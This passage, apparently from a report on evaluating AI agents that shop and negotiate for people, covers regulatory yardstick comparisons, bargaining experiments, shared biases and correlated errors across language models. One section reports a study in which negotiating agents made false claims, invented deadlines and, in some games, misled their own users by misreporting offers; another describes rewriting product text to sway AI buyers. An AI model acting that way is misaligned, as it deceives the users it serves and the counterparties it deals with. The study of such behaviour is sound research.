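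The CMA was stricter about the Bristol Water and SES Water mergers, finding that they had harmed Ofwat's comparisons or were likely to. It decided both cases after a preliminary review, which requires only a realistic prospect of harm, so the findings don't prove that a comparator had become more valuable. But the CMA expects the loss of each further comparator to matter more as fewer remain.

The CMA proposed that Ofwat should keep separate cost and performance information about SES Water, a remedy that the consumer body CCW supported in *Our response to CMA's consultation*. This keeps SES Water as a separate observation in Ofwat's data, but it can't keep that observation fully independent, because Pennon now controls the costs of both companies.

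### Luck in executive pay

Company boards can compare performance much more easily than Ofwat can, because the share prices of rival firms are public. Under Holmström's theory, boards would use those prices to remove the effect of industry-wide luck from a chief executive's pay. Findings from American companies differ on how much boards do this.

Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy reported in 1990 that chief executives' pay rose with their own firm's performance and fell as the market and industry performed better, as it should under the theory. In 2001, however, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that pay responded as strongly to a dollar of performance due to luck as to any other dollar. They defined luck as changes outside the executive's control, such as a rise in the oil price for the head of an oil company. Better-governed firms rewarded luck less, which suggests that some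 executives have too much influence over their own pay.

Later work has not settled the matter. In 2006 Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn found that executives gained more from good luck than they lost from bad luck. Naveen Daniel, Yuanzhi Li and Lalitha Naveen re-examined this in 2020 and found no such asymmetry. Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan found in 2015 that boards were more likely to dismiss chief executives after a bad period for the whole industry, which shouldn't happen if boards filter out industry luck.

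A board can have a good reason to pay a manager for luck. In a boom, other firms may offer the manager more, and the board has to match them. Copies of an AI model receive no outside offers, so bicycle buyers don't need to pay for luck for that reason. Bertrand and Mullainathan's explanation is more worrying for the buyers. A provider that designs its own pricing and holds most of the data has more influence over its pay than most executives. If it earned a share of savings in a week when bicycle prices fell, it would have little reason to suggest subtracting the effect of the fall.

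### What carries over to copies of one model

To choose alike, the students had to write messages, raise their costs as a signal or trust a stranger not to cheat, and in part B of the Groningen experiment they fell short of full collusion in 47% of rounds. Copies of an AI agent follow the same policy from the first round, without messages or trust. The students' collusion rates therefore can't be used to predict how often copies will choose alike.

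Agents that choose alike can also choose well. Two colluding students both picked a cost of 12 because it paid them the most, whereas copies of an AI agent may all bargain well if their provider trained them to. The experiments show which costs separate decision-makers choose under each rule, but a provider faces different incentives from theirs.

If one provider controlled every firm in the Groningen experiment and gave them all the same cost c, the price would be c under all four rules, because the average cost, a rival's cost and the minimum cost would all equal c. Profit would be zero, leaving only the managerial benefit, and the provider would do best at c = 12. The price would therefore be 12 under every rule, and a regulator could not lower it by switching between them. In the experiment, students' prices ranged from 9.80 to 11.65 depending on the rule.

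Potters and colleagues advise regulators to beware of rules that leave firms little profit when they compete. That advice does not carry over either, because a single provider has no agreement with other firms to abandon.

The water cases carry over better to AI agents because they depend on independent control. Bournemouth's pipes and customers remained after the merger, but Ofwat lost a comparator because the company was no longer independently controlled. By the same reasoning, 1,000 copies from one provider count as one comparator for judging how good the model is. Losing one copy out of 1,000 makes the average price about 0.05% less precise. If buyers instead use the average of three providers as their standard and two of them start using the same model, that model counts for two thirds of the average, and the error from differences between models is multiplied by √(5/3), an increase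 of about 29%.

In the SES Water decision, the CMA also describes how measures of precision can mislead. If two companies with similar operations have very different costs, merging their figures reduces the scatter, so the regulator's error bands can narrow and its model looks more reliable. But the difference in costs may have been the most useful information in the data, a sign that one company was inefficient or that the model had left something out. The same could happen in the bicycle market if more people stopped haggling for themselves and used copies of one model. Prices would probably vary less and their average would look more trustworthy, but the data would no longer include the purchases that could have shown that the model overpays.

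## Experiments with AI agents that trade for people

A person who sees one deal cannot tell what a better model or better instructions would have achieved. Researchers can find out by rerunning the deal with one thing changed. Several have done this with AI delegates since 2025, in one case with goods that people really owned.

### The same goods in four markets

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a second-hand market that the company ran in December 2025 for 69 employees in San Francisco. Claude, its AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent received $100 to spend and instructions based on its employee's interview. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

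The market ran four times with the same people, goods and instructions. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time. In runs B and C, each agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only the deals in run A were real, but participants did not learn this until they had answered a survey about all four runs. Run A produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

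Comparing the average prices of Opus and Haiku users would have been misleading, because one person might be selling a snowboard and another a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic therefore compared sales of the same item. Its method amounts to writing the price of item j in run r as

pⱼᵣ = vⱼ + λᵣ + α · Sⱼᵣ + β · Bⱼᵣ + eⱼᵣ

where vⱼ is the item's value, λᵣ is anything that moved all prices in that run, and eⱼᵣ is chance. S is 1 if the seller's agent was Opus and 0 if it was Haiku, and B does the same for the buyer's agent. Subtracting an item's price in one run from its price in another removes vⱼ. This is relative evaluation in practice, with the item's value in the role of the common shock. The effect of the model remains because the two sales used different models.

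A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with an Opus seller and $35 with a Haiku seller. The same seller sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 in one run and $38 in another. Runs B and C included 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one run and a Haiku agent sold in the other, and the Opus agents got $3.64 more per item on average.

A second estimate used all 782 deals in the four runs and controlled for the model on each side. Opus sellers received $2.68 more for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given an average price of $20.05 and a median of $12. Runs A and D don't allow a comparison between models, but their sales improve the estimate of each item's value.

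Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This raw gap of $5.55 is more than twice the $2.45 estimated after correcting for item value, probably in part because the two groups bought different things. Even the corrected figures may be too high, because the agents chose which deals to pursue, and Anthropic points out that Opus agents may have found better opportunities.

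### If everyone had the weaker model

Haiku's weakness was visible in runs B and C because about half the participants had Opus. Anthropic did not run a market in which everyone had Haiku, so the study cannot show how people fare when all the agents are equally weak. Users in such a market would have found no disadvantage by comparing their results with one another's.

The average price would probably not have revealed it either. A Haiku seller gets $2.68 less and a Haiku buyer pays $2.45 more. If the two effects add up, switching everyone from Opus to Haiku would lower the average price by only 23 cents.

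Any harm to the group would have to come from deals that the agents missed or goods that went to the wrong people. Opus users completed 2.07 more deals than Haiku users on average, which is a large difference because the average participant in run A took part in about 5.4. Opus agents may have won deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made, in which case an all-Haiku market would trade just as much, or Haiku agents may have overlooked available deals, in which case it would trade less. The mixed runs cannot distinguish between these explanations.

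Evidence from other games suggests that the group would lose something. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models. More capable models increased the parties' combined gains and also took more from weaker opponents. The games involved allocating items, bargaining over treaties and dividing public budgets, so a second-hand market may work differently.

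The weaknesses of buyers and sellers also don't always offset each other as fully as they seem to in Project Deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and real estate, each against every other model and against itself. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If the discount depends that much more on the seller's model, replacing every agent with a weaker one could shift money from sellers to buyers.

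### Why users of the weaker model did not notice

Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Opus users were 0.22 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.378).

They also ranked their results in the four runs from best to worst. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher. With so few people, this is weak evidence either way. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to favor the same model for the result to reach the usual 5% significance level. If two thirds of all users preferred their Opus results, a test with 28 people would detect that preference only about 38% of the time.

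Luck can explain much of the rest. Anthropic's article doesn't report how much the price of the same item differed between the two all-Opus runs, which would be the most direct measure of luck among copies. The test on the 44 items allows a rough estimate instead. Its average difference of $3.64 and p-value of 0.011 imply that the differences had a standard deviation of about $9. If both sales contributed equally to that variation, each price varied by about $6.40 for reasons other than the item's value. Those reasons include the buyer's model and differences in how much Opus helped with each item, so the variation from luck alone may be somewhat smaller.

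If the differences follow a bell curve, Haiku got the better price for about one item in three. The average participant in run A sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7 items. Over that many deals, having Haiku costs an estimated $14 or so, while the standard deviation from other sources of variation is about $15. A person would need to take part in several such markets to notice the difference reliably.

Participants also cared about more than price. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. If he paid less for it than anyone else did, a price comparison would count the purchase as a success.

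In the survey, 46% said they would pay for an agent like this. A provider that relied on its users' satisfaction would have earned little extra by giving them the better model.

### When the author of the instructions matters

Anthropic also had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had told their agents to negotiate aggressively, such as by starting with very low offers. This seemed to make no difference. Aggressive sellers got roughly $6 more for the items they sold, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference fell to about $0.95, which was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, which was also not significant.

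*Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, suggests the opposite. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for an agent buying a used 2020 Toyota Camry and one for an agent selling it. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions in simulations as often as they liked, and they earned a bonus that rose with their agents' gains. People also negotiated the same sale directly with each other.

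Everyone had the same goal, so differences in taste could not explain differences in results. According to a summary by the company Ellmo, every agent also ran on the same model and received its author's text in the same template. Bargaining outcomes were still at least as dispersed as those between people, which suggests that using copies of one model does not make outcomes uniform.

Some of that dispersion is luck, because a model can respond differently to identical instructions. To test whether luck could explain all of the dispersion, Imas and colleagues had each agent face many opponents, so that luck would largely average out. Results still differed systematically depending on who had written the instructions.

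Personal characteristics such as gender and personality explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes. Embeddings of the instructions, which represent a text's content as a list of numbers, explained 63%. That figure may be too high unless it was tested on instructions that weren't used in the fitting, because an embedding usually has hundreds of numbers and can fit accidental patterns. Even so, the instructions were clearly a major difference between the copies.

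Imas and colleagues call the skill of getting an AI agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency" and find that it varies considerably between people. A bonus for the ten purchasing officers would reward this skill.

Because instructions affect the results, some gaps between groups are harder to interpret. The agents could not see the gender of the people who wrote their instructions, but gender still helped predict the results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. An analyst who found that women got worse deals than men from one model might therefore blame bias in the model when the instructions were the cause. Audits that change only a name and pronouns, like the one by Born, Curhan and Bowles, avoid this confusion.

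### Why the two studies disagree

Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is somewhat in tension with *Agentic Interactions*. Anthropic also concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, while Imas and colleagues report in that paper that better models made little difference.

Part of the disagreement may come from imprecise estimates. The p-value of 0.778 for aggressive buyers implies a 95% confidence interval from about $3.30 less to about $4.50 more than other buyers paid, so the data don't rule out that aggressive instructions saved a buyer more than the $2.45 that Opus saved. For sellers, the interval runs from a loss of about $0.80 to a gain of about $2.70, which is roughly the benefit of Opus.

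Anthropic assigned models at random, but participants chose their own negotiating style. People who asked for aggressive bargaining may have had different goods or valued them differently. The comparison of styles includes an attempt to correct for this, but it is less reliable than one with randomly assigned styles.

More importantly, the studies measured different things. Anthropic tested a single yes-or-no feature, whereas the 63% reflects everything in a text that its embedding can represent, including when to make a first offer, how quickly to concede and when to walk away. These instructions could have a large effect even if tone had none. Anthropic also corrected for asking prices, although setting a good asking price is part of instructing an agent well.

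Participants also put more work into their instructions in the car experiment than in Project Deal. In the car experiment, they wrote a strategy, tested it and had money at stake. In Project Deal, they answered questions for a few minutes, and Anthropic built the instructions from their answers, which may have made the agents more alike.

The bargaining situations differed too. When a buyer and seller have $4,000 to divide, skill can greatly affect how much each gets. In Project Deal, the median item cost only $12, and a seller could wait for another bidder. The ruby's price rose partly because several agents wanted it.

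An aggressive agent may also lose some deals by demanding more, so its total could end up much the same as a friendly agent's. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people designed and refined instructions for agents that bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. MIT Sloan reports that warmth helped the agents reach deals.

Instructions probably matter when people put work into them and have something to bargain over, but telling an agent to be tough is probably a poor use of them. The disagreement about models is harder to resolve. It could depend on how much the tested models differed or on how difficult the task was, since finding a buyer among 69 people and agreeing on a price requires more than dividing a known sum with one opponent.

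### Biases that every copy shares

Users who compare results can detect differences in instructions, but not a preference that all copies of an agent share. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* measured one such preference, for certain positions on a shopping page. The researchers created 500 pages for each of eight product categories. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, placed at random, with random changes to prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored". The agent had to choose one product from the page for a typical person.

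They then fitted a formula that gives each product a score U based on its features and its place on the page. The probability that the agent chooses product j is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum runs over all eight products. If the products are identical, only the effect of their place remains, and an unbiased agent would choose each of them 12.5% of the time. The published estimates imply these probabilities instead.

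| Model | Most favored place | Probability | Least favored place | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

GPT-4.1 was almost nine times as likely to choose a product in the position it favored most as the same product in the position it favored least.

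Suppose a shop always puts one fitness watch at the top left, and 1,000 people send copies of GPT-4.1 to buy a watch. Many of the copies choose that one. Users who compare their purchases cannot separate the watch's appeal from the effect of its position, though their wide agreement looks like a sign that the watch is good. In the same way, the bicycle prices could not be used to separate the effect of the transit strike from that of the shared $5 overpayment.

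Randomizing the layout separates a product's appeal from the effect of its position on the page. Each product appears in each position about an eighth of the time, so good and bad products are spread evenly. Without a position bias, every position would receive about 12.5% of the purchases. With 4,000 choices per model, chance alone would move that share by only about half a percentage point. The random layout provides a standard from outside the group of copies, so the experiment doesn't need a better agent for comparison.

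Comparing the models with each other would have revealed only part of this bias. It would have shown that they favored different columns, but all three favored the top row, and that shared preference would have looked like agreement on quality.

Telling an agent to ignore position did not significantly reduce its position bias. Replacing the page with a ranked list of product data did not either, so the bias does not depend on how the model reads an image. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a correction for the old preference would have strengthened the new one.

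Other tasks had one objectively right choice because the products were identical except that one cost less. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper product about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, failed more than 63% of the time when the discount was 1%.

Sellers can exploit such shared preferences. In another test, an AI agent rewrote a product's description to appeal to AI buyers, and the product's market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. A single rewrite produced a significant gain in a quarter of the experiments. If many shoppers use the same model, one rewrite could influence all their agents.

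### Taking the first offer

A shared bias can also be mistaken for luck. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents represent customers and businesses. The customers want Mexican restaurants or contractors that meet certain requirements, and their agents search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay. Because the businesses, the customers and their preferences are all artificial, the researchers can compare each customer's result with the best possible choice.

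With ideal search results, the best models came close to that optimum, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models tested had a severe bias towards the first proposal they received. Responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

The bicycle market shows how such a bias could escape notice. Suppose each buyer's copy receives three offers, at $165, $175 and $185, in random order. A copy that waits for all three pays $165, while one that takes the first pays $175 on average, so the bias costs each buyer an average of $10. Individual buyers pay $165, $175 or $185, depending on which seller replied first. When they compare results, they see prices with a standard deviation of about $8, attribute the differences to luck, and take the peer average of $175 to be the market price.

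Someone who read the records could find the bias toward first offers, because a copy that judges offers on price should accept the first of three only a third of the time. The rejected and unread offers are more useful for finding it than other people's purchases. In the simulated market, the researchers had the full records and a calculated optimum.

### Matching the users as well as the goods

These experiments hold constant many things that vary between real users, including some that seem unrelated to the model, such as the spending limit. Zhu and colleagues gave buyer agents different budgets for the same products and told all of them to get the lowest price they could. Agents with smaller budgets held out longer and obtained significantly larger discounts. A bicycle buyer who allows her copy to spend $300 may therefore pay more than one who sets a limit of $200, even if both want the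 cheapest bicycle.

Whether the user takes part in the negotiation also matters. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in seven bargaining games, including the sale of a bicycle, always with the same model on both sides. In the basic condition, each agent received its user's preferences in writing and negotiated alone. In the other main condition, one agent could instead consult a user before and during the negotiation, and the user had to approve the deal. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. The two conditions together took 11,200 runs, 100 for each combination of game, model and condition.

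Two further conditions separated the user's presence from what the user contributed.

| User's role | Average change in payout compared with no user |
|---|---|
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% |
| Takes part only in the opening consultation | +7.0% |
| Sends only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% |

A user who only watched made no difference to payouts. The gain came from what the user told the agent, and about half of it came from the opening conversation. In the bicycle sale, the gain averaged 12.4% but varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 20.1%, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost 0.6%, which was not significant. In two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods, a user's participation had no significant effect on average.

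The 13.7% advantage combines the effects of the user's advice, a different way of receiving information and an additional veto. An agent on its own read the user's private information in its instructions, while an agent with a user had to ask for it, and the user could refuse the final deal. The other side had no user, and in a sale one side's gain on price is the other's loss, so the advantage might disappear if both users took part.

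The comparison of the 1,000 bicycle buyers therefore has to account for who takes part. Suppose that buyers normally gain $20 from a deal and that 300 of them take part throughout. A 12.4% increase would give those 300 about $2.50 more. With individual noise of $10, no single buyer would notice, but the averages for participants and non-participants would differ by more than three standard errors. An analyst who didn't know which buyers had taken part might attribute the difference to a fault in some copies.

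User participation also roughly doubled the rate at which agents used tactics such as false claims and invented deadlines against the other side, according to an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, that read the negotiations. One agent threatened to turn to other buyers although the game had none. In 14.3% of games, agents misled or unjustifiably pressured their own users, for example by misreporting the latest offer.

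This happened even with users who sent only neutral messages, and it did not correlate with payouts. If a buyer's copy lied to the seller, the price would therefore look ordinary to the buyer and to anyone who compared it with their own.

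## Other models, people and fixed standards as outside comparisons

Telling a shared flaw from a change in the market requires an outside yardstick, a standard that does not come from copies of the same model. The bicycle buyers could give some of the purchases to another provider's model, an earlier version of their own model, or a person who haggles well. They could also test the model on a practice deal where they already know the best possible price.

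### Another provider's model

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 buyers, chosen at random, use a rival model in the same week. The transit strike raises prices for both groups, so comparing their average savings removes its effect but leaves the effect of any flaw that only one model has. With noise of $10 per deal, chance alone gives the difference between the averages a standard deviation of about $1.05, so a flaw that reduces savings by $5 per deal is easy to see. The comparison adds little expense because those 100 people needed an agent anyway.

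The difficulty is that the rival may have the same flaw. Let f₀ be the flaw of the buyers' model and f₁ to fₖ the flaws of k other models. To a buyer who knows none of them, each is a random amount with a mean of zero and variance v, and any two have correlation r. Each flaw then splits into a part g that all the models have in common and a part sⱼ of the model's own:

fⱼ = g + sⱼ

The common part has variance r · v, and each separate part has variance (1 − r) · v. Comparing the buyers' model with the average of the others gives

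f₀ − (f₁ + … + fₖ)/k = s₀ − (s₁ + … + sₖ)/k

The common part has dropped out. The remaining parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)/k = v(1 − r)(1 + 1/k)

If the flaws are unrelated (r = 0), a comparison with one rival has variance 2v, half of which comes from the rival's flaw. With more rivals, their flaws average out and the variance falls towards v. At r = 0.6, adding rivals lowers the variance from 0.8v towards 0.4v. The last two columns of the table give the share of the variance in f₀ that a comparison with k rivals accounts for, (1 − r) · k/(k + 1).

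| Other models (k) | Variance shown, r = 0 | Variance shown, r = 0.6 | Share of the flaw revealed, r = 0 | Share of the flaw revealed, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00v | 0.80v | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.50v | 0.60v | 67% | 27% |
| 4 | 1.25v | 0.50v | 80% | 32% |
| 10 | 1.10v | 0.44v | 91% | 36% |
| No limit | 1.00v | 0.40v | 100% | 40% |

Suppose flaws have a standard deviation of $5. At r = 0.6, one rival reduces the buyer's uncertainty about her own model's flaw from $5 to $4.47, and an unlimited number of rivals would reduce it only to $3.87. The remaining uncertainty is about g, and comparing models cannot reduce it.

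The formula also assumes that flaws average out to zero across models. If models generally tend to overpay, comparing them won't reveal that tendency either, even at r = 0.

### How often different models err alike

The closest evidence to guessing a price comes from Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked each of 15 open-weight models 529 of these questions, about 350 times per question, and measured errors in powers of ten. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models.

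A single answer includes random variation, so a model's average error on each question better reflects its flaws. These averages had a correlation of 0.83 between models, but a few questions with extreme answers inflated it. Methods less sensitive to such questions gave 0.64 to 0.67, so a correlation of 0.6 is realistic, at least for this task and for fairly small models. Mistakes in the answer key could make models appear to share errors, but removing the suspicious 5.5% of questions changed the shared error by only about 5%.

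All 15 models also overestimated on average, although for five of them this could have been chance. Averaging 15 models should cut unrelated biases to about a quarter of their size, but here it did not reduce the bias at all. Mixing five models of similar accuracy lowered the error by 6.6% compared with using each model alone, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined far more models. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

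| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

These are rates of agreement, so they can't be used as r in the formula. A third test came closer to measuring r. Kim and colleagues compared human ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions with ratings from twenty models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors were correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because any quirk in a human rating counts as an error by both models.

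Switching to another company's model helped only a little. On HELM, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs. A model whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher agreed with others about 5.5 points more often. The bicycle buyers would naturally choose a strong model as their yardstick, but a strong model's errors are more likely to match those of other models.

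Models from different companies may be the same model. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

Smaller studies found similar results. If the errors of k models have correlation r, the models provide as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1) · r) independent models, a number that never exceeds 1/r. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged the same items, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated a correlation of 0.52 for five models, making them equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

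A majority vote can therefore be worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. For the bicycle buyers, this suggests looking at the rival that pays least over many purchases as well as at the average rival, because if one model regularly gets a lower price, a lower price was available.

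*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest correlation among these studies, but its result is also the hardest to interpret. The study asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

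This figure probably overstates how much the models' flaws have in common. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose two perfect forecasters both give an event a 30% chance, and it happens. Both have an error of −0.7, although neither made a mistake. Luck in the outcomes acts as a common shock and raises the correlation. But it would also raise the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro quotes for human forecasters, so the models do seem to be more alike than people are.

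### Looking for a model that errs differently

If company names are a poor guide, buyers need another way to choose a rival. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to use how models write to predict which ones fail together. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, which gave 703 pairs of models to compare.

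Their measure relies on file compression. A compression program shortens text by exploiting patterns, so two responses with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately. If C(x) is the compressed length of x and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

For example, if each response compresses to 1,000 bytes and the two together compress to 1,600, the distance is 0.6. Some of this distance reflects only which characters each model uses, so Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response, measured the distances again and kept the part of the original distances that the shuffled texts did not explain.

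On ten sets of questions with known answers, pairs of models with more distant writing patterns were less likely to give the same wrong answer. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the closest pairs and 0.086 among the most distant. Distance in meaning made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 among the closest pairs and 0.139 among the most distant.

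The association depends on the adjustment for shuffled text, since without it the more distant pairs failed together slightly more often. It is also too weak to certify any particular pair as independent, and even the most distant pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. At best it can help shortlist rivals, and a direct test on the task in question is safer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) used a Gemma model to check the work of Qwen models, in the expectation that it would make different mistakes. The Gemma model's errors resembled those of the larger Qwen model more closely than the two Qwen models' errors resembled each other.

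### Hard questions or a shared flaw?

One objection to all these measurements is that models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that nobody can say models agree too much without first deciding how much independent models would agree, a baseline they call a null model.

Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%, so their results agree on 58%. Now suppose half the questions are easy and each model gets 95% of them right, while the other half are hard and each gets 45% right. Each model still scores 70%, and their errors on each question are still independent, but their results now agree on 70.5% of questions. An analyst who ignored difficulty would report 12.5 percentage points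 of excess agreement.

Jo and colleagues reanalyzed data from the two leaderboards in this light. They borrowed a formula from educational testing, in which the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

Φ(aᵢ · θⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is the question's easiness (a low value means a hard question), aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. They fitted this formula and measured the remaining correlation. When they treated all questions as equally hard, they found strong positive correlations, as earlier researchers had. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative.

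That could mean that the models share almost no flaws, or that the formula attributes their shared failures to the difficulty of the questions. Analysts have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model in the data has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard.

Jo and colleagues showed this in a second experiment. They found almost no excess correlation when they used only OpenAI's models, although models from one company probably share much of their design and training data. Correlation among the OpenAI models appeared as they added other companies' models. They also trained 40 random forests, a much simpler kind of prediction program, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The forests too looked independent of one another until the researchers added other kinds of programs to the data.

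Theory explains both experiments. Jo and colleagues prove that some null model can explain away any pattern of agreement. If two models fail together on a tenth of the questions, an analyst can declare those questions impossible for both, which leaves no correlation. A less extreme null model leaves some correlation, which shrinks towards zero as the null model becomes more flexible. They also prove that the data determine question difficulty and model ability more precisely when the models and questions are more varied. With very similar models, which share the most flaws, many combinations of difficulty and ability fit almost equally well, so their shared flaws are the hardest to measure.

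An analyst can attribute some of a shared failure to the questions instead of the models without changing the fit, just as the buyer could attribute the $5 overpayment to the transit strike instead of the flaw. Adding more models of the same kind does not help separate the two explanations. But the strike's effect on prices is a fact about the market that can be estimated from sales made without the model, whereas Jo and colleagues treat difficulty as meaningful only relative to a particular set of models and questions.

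Jo and colleagues do not rule out shared flaws. They recommend choosing varied models and questions, using theory to decide what the null model may explain away, and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable null models. If it does not, the analyst should look for the reason. In the Hugging Face data, an analysis that allowed for two kinds of ability split the models into two clusters, which matched who had built the models rather than what subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real sharing. The HELM models differed mainly in overall accuracy, so those data cannot settle the question.

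Two other studies show how much the results depend on these choices. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns beyond overall skill in the errors of 24 models. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, which depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. By contrast, adjusting for difficulty changed little in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). The average correlation among eight models across 62 tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.84 after the researchers controlled for how far answers to each question deviated on average.

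The cause of the agreement matters less for the bicycle buyers. If every model overpays, comparing them with each other hides the loss, whether they overpay because a certain kind of seller is hard to read or because they all learned the same bad habit. A failure is a flaw unless no buyer could have done better, and the models' own results cannot establish whether one could.

### Shared errors that more training can remove

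If rival models tend to fail together, developers might try to train them to fail on different cases. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask how well this can work when all the models learn from the same data. They study yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a bicycle listing is honest, and the chance that all k models get the same case wrong. A buyer who compares the models would see a disagreement if even one were right, but has no reason for suspicion when they all give the same wrong answer.

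Some shared errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose one honest listing in 1,000 is of an unusual kind, and developers train all the models on the same 1,000 listings. There is a 37% chance that the data contain no listing of this kind, in which case all the models may reject such listings because nothing in the data distinguishes them from dishonest ones. With t times as much data, the chance that the kind is missing is about e^(−t), so reducing it to 1% takes 4.6 times as much data and reducing it to 0.1% takes 6.9 times as much. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no learning method can avoid this. The amount of data may have to grow in proportion to log(1/γ) to bring the chance of joint failure down to γ, and training more models on the same data does not remove that requirement.

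Other errors come from the random choices that a program makes during training, and here extra models can help. The proof requires a learning method whose verdict on any given case depends little on which data it happened to receive. More precisely, if developers fix the random choices and train on two independent sets of data, the two verdicts must match with probability at least 1 − ρ. Let q be the chance that a single trained model gets the case wrong, and suppose q is below one half. If developers train k models on the same data with fresh random choices each time, the chance that all of them fail is at most

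(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of the possible sets of data. If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, three models all fail at most 0.8% of the time, and this holds for at least 90% of data sets.

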